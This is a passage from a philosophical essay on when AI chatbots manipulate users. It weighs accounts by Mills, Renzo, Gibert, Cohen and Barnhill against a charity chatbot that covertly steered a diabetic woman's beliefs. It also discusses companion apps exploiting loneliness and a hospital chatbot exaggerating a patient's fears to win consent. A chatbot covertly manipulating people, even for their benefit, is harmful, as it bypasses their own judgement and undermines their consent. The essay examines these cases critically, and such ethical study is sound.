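One reply is that people with false beliefs are less able to achieve their own aims, which is plausibly a loss of autonomy. Defenders can also agree with Buss that the manipulation lovers would accept is not wrong. Martin and Strudler, in *Much Ado About Truth*, likewise disagree with her about how much autonomy explains.

The reply about false beliefs works well against a company that deceives its users. But it supports the charity, because the woman's false belief kept her from achieving her own aim. Anyone who objects to the charity on grounds of autonomy needs a different argument, such as that she had no chance to examine what was changing her mind.

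### Using someone's reasoning as a means

Claudia Mills writes that manipulators treat reasons as "causal levers", choosing whichever reason will move the other person, good or bad. This explanation draws on Kant's idea that we shouldn't treat people as mere things, and it fits the charity's chatbot well. The charity had excellent reasons to offer but used unpleasant associations instead, treating the woman like a device to be adjusted. But if we follow Kant too closely, only unemotional argument will be acceptable, and a doctor who showed worry in front of the woman would be doing something wrong.

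Massimo Renzo argues that manipulators leave people able to act for reasons but make that ability serve the manipulators' own ends. The woman still plans her meals and doses intelligently, and the charity's scheme depends on her doing so. The scheme arguably serves her ends too, since she wants to be healthy, but Renzo answers that even a well-meaning manipulator doesn't leave her free to decide whether and how to pursue those ends. "I am still imposing my end on you," he writes of such cases.

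In *Manipulation and Respect for Persons*, Cohen (2025) agrees that manipulators treat people somewhat like machines, but denies that this has to be disrespectful. He thinks manipulation is often essential to politeness and to protecting people's privacy. For example, a host might quickly change the subject when someone brings up a guest's divorce. This is a good reason to think some manipulation is respectful, but it does little to defend the charity, because the charity decides what the woman will believe about her own treatment, while the host spares the guest an awkward moment.

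### Gibert's reductive view

Sophie Gibert argued in 2023 that manipulation is never wrong simply because it is manipulation. On this view, when it is wrong, the manipulator has infringed some other right against interference. People sometimes call such rights "autonomy rights", but Gibert explains in an extract on Soziopolis that they aren't rights against being prevented from acting autonomously.

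*Manipulation in Work and Play* (Parmer, 2024) describes several of Gibert's examples. A saleswoman shows a customer the suits first so that their high prices make him willing to pay more for a tie. A basketball player taunts an opponent for playing it safe so that he will make risky, bad plays. A negotiator gets a hostage taker to surrender by exploiting his fragile masculinity. Each makes the other person reason worse, but Gibert thinks none of them does anything even slightly wrong.

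On her view, the charity wronged the woman only if it infringed some other right of hers. It may have infringed a right to make her own medical decisions, or a right to control how others use what she tells them about her health. If she had agreed in advance to let the service use any safe method to encourage her to follow medical advice, she might have no complaint.

Parmer isn't convinced by the examples. Locking people up is normally wrong, even though we don't owe a hostage taker an apology for arresting him. Boxers may knock each other out, but that doesn't make knocking people out generally acceptable. In the same way, the conventions of a game or a negotiation can permit manipulation that would be wrong elsewhere. Parmer adds that many people do object to such tactics in sport, business and the courts.

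Parmer also discusses a case that is difficult for Gibert. Molly and Sue both want to date Tom, who isn't tall. Molly tells him, truthfully, that Sue has only ever dated tall men, hoping he will wrongly conclude that Sue isn't interested. Gibert's explanation is that Tom has a right not to be misled. Parmer thinks it is arbitrary to accept this right while denying a right against manipulation, at least without a general theory of which rights we have. The charity's case is even harder for Gibert, because the chatbot didn't mislead the woman about cinnamon or insulin, and if it misled her at all, it was about what the service was doing.

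Whatever the right explanation, the charity had good reason to try an open conversation first. If manipulation is at all wrong, the charity needs to show that nothing less objectionable would have worked, which would be difficult because LLMs have reduced belief in conspiracy theories by openly giving people evidence, and open persuasion worked far better than stealth in Kalla's experiment. Even someone who sees nothing wrong with the hidden method should therefore prefer the open one. The hidden method would be easier to defend if the woman refused to discuss the subject and was in immediate danger.

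### A concept without a strict definition

All these explanations assume that we can tell which influences are manipulation. Felicia Ackerman argued in 1995 that no strict definition is possible. She thinks we associate the word with several features, including deceptiveness, pressure, shrewdness and playing on non-rational impulses, but that none of them is necessary or sufficient. This would explain why every definition has counterexamples, such as nagging for the hidden-influence account.

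Shlomo Cohen calls manipulation a cluster concept and lists ten criteria for it in *Manipulation: The Anatomy* (2025). Two concern the kind and intensity of the influencer's intention. Four concern the method: whether it acts on the target's mind, exploits a psychological vulnerability, bypasses or subverts rational control, and isn't transparent. The other four are the effect on the target, whether the influence is for the influencer's own sake, whether it makes the target a pawn in a larger plan, and how little people would expect such influence in the situation. The more of these criteria an influence meets, the closer it is to a typical case of manipulation.

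A companion app that exploits a user's loneliness to keep him talking, for the company's benefit, meets most of the criteria. The charity's chatbot meets several, but it acts for the woman's sake and does her good. An openly partisan chatbot that gives accurate figures meets few. On this view, whether some chatbots manipulate their users may not have a yes-or-no answer. But the list doesn't include a rule for weighing the criteria. Cohen thinks we perceive which combinations count as manipulation, but that doesn't settle the disagreement when two people perceive the same chatbot differently.

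Cohen also claims that manipulation is "not even typically bad". In *An Elusive Concept* (2025), he gives examples of manipulation from an ordinary morning. You have set your alarm clock ten minutes fast to get yourself out of bed. Your daughter won't change out of her pyjamas, so you tell her that she can show she is truly grown up by dressing faster than you do. The delay makes you late, and you exaggerate the reason in a message to a sensitive colleague so that she won't feel slighted.

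In *How to Think about the Basic Moral Status of Manipulation*, Cohen argues that some manipulation is a "social lubricant" without which people could hardly cooperate. He also argues that no feature that makes manipulation wrong, such as deception or disrespect, is present in every case. In *On Manipulation in Politics* (2025), he argues that manipulation is sometimes needed to get people to engage with political information at all.

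These arguments show that manipulation in Cohen's broad sense isn't always wrong, but any particular case may still be wrong because of some feature of its own. Similarly, according to the encyclopedia entry, all neutral definitions leave us to explain why the wrongful cases are wrong.

Several of Cohen's examples also involve people who know each other well. Greenspan thinks manipulation is a problem because it sets unfair terms of social exchange, and what is fair depends partly on the relationship. A parent may use a trick to get a small child out of her pyjamas, but a company has no such relationship with millions of strangers.

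### Judging the troubling feature instead

We may not need to agree on what manipulation is. *How philosophy might contribute to the practical ethics of online manipulation* (Barnhill, 2022) discusses Barack Obama's 2012 campaign, which recorded the issues that undecided voters cared about most and sent them his positions on those issues. If all the messages were true and informative, then on one account they weren't psychological manipulation, because they improved the voters' understanding. On another account, whether they were manipulation depends on whether voters ought to think about a broader range of policies. Barnhill doubts that philosophers will ever agree on a definition.

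She suggests asking what made someone call the influence manipulative, and then whether that feature is objectionable. She asks, for example, whether the influence is covert or misleading, overloads people with information, or plays on their weaknesses. For the AI that beat champion debaters, one would ask whether it made more claims than people can sensibly weigh. That seems easier to investigate than whether the AI was manipulating them.

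Barnhill also warns that a strict definition can make people overlook bad influence. If manipulation has to be covert, an advertisement that openly stirs up racist fears doesn't count, and critics may stop examining it. Calling an influence manipulation also doesn't settle what anyone should do about it. Some manipulation may be as harmless as a white lie, and some may be justified by its benefits to public health. Even when manipulation is wrong, trying to prevent it can be a mistake, for instance if a company would have to judge whether political speech is true.

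Sunstein's approach to the law is similar. Gibert would ask directly which rights the influencer has infringed. Parmer doubts that Gibert's approach makes things easier, because people disagree about rights too. One disputed right may be a right against manipulation, and we would have to work out what manipulation is to decide whether that right exists.

### Objections to honest influence

Suppose most people took their questions about politics to one company's chatbot, and all its answers were accurate, balanced and open about who had written its instructions. Under nearly all the definitions, this wouldn't be manipulation, but there would still be reasons to object.

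One objection is that the company would have a great deal of unaccountable power. It could change its chatbot's answers at any time, and the public couldn't vote it out. Barnhill notes that people who complain that an election was manipulated sometimes mean that a party such as a foreign government shouldn't be influencing it at all. People could object to the company's position on similar grounds. Newspaper owners have long had some of this power, but anyone can buy a paper and criticise what it prints, whereas a chatbot's answers are private and may differ from one user to the next. Making the chatbot more honest wouldn't remove this objection, but outside audits and real competition might reduce it.

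People might also become dependent on the chatbot. A driver who always follows a satnav may never learn his way around town, even if the satnav has never misled him. It is sensible to depend on a reliable source, as patients depend on doctors, but less so if one can no longer tell when the source is wrong. Cheng and colleagues' experiments, in which people preferred approving chatbots, also suggest that people don't necessarily choose the most reliable source. It is much less clear whether years of asking chatbots about politics would weaken people's judgement.

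A further objection is that people's thinking might become less varied. If everyone relies on the same source, they will share its mistakes, and fewer people will be able to notice them. Variety of opinion matters on questions that are still open or that depend on people's values, though not on settled questions such as whether cinnamon can replace insulin.

### Blame, consent and law

Even if we can judge chatbots without the word "manipulation", the word is still useful for assigning blame, among other things. Suppose one user has a false belief because a chatbot made a mistake, and another has the same belief because a company planted it. Only the second has been manipulated, and he will probably feel a resentment that the first won't.

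Parmer points out that people complain of manipulation all the time. If Gibert is right, each of these complaints is either mistaken or about something else, and she needs to explain why so many people misunderstand what happened to them. Barnhill could reply that the user should complain about what the company did, such as hiding its aim. This is often the better complaint, because the company can't answer it by disputing the definition of manipulation.

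The word also matters for consent. Medical ethicists widely hold that consent obtained by manipulation isn't valid. If a hospital's chatbot gets a patient to agree to an operation by exaggerating her fears, the surgeon shouldn't rely on her agreement. A list of troubling features is not enough here, because someone still has to decide which of them make consent invalid. The same question arises when a companion app gets a user to share his private messages by telling him it will feel hurt if he refuses.

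Judges can't avoid the word either, since it is in the EU's ban. They can base their decisions on particular features of an influence, but they still have to say whether those features amount to manipulation in the legal sense.

People can also misuse the accusation. The encyclopedia entry describes Sarah Skwire's criticism of a book about manipulative marketing by the economists George Akerlof and Robert Shiller. She suspects they call some practices manipulative because they consider the customers' choices irrational. An accusation meant to protect people's autonomy can then become a reason to ignore their choices, especially if they have little power. Someone who dislikes an election result might say that chatbots manipulated the other side's voters, even if the chatbots had changed their minds with accurate information.
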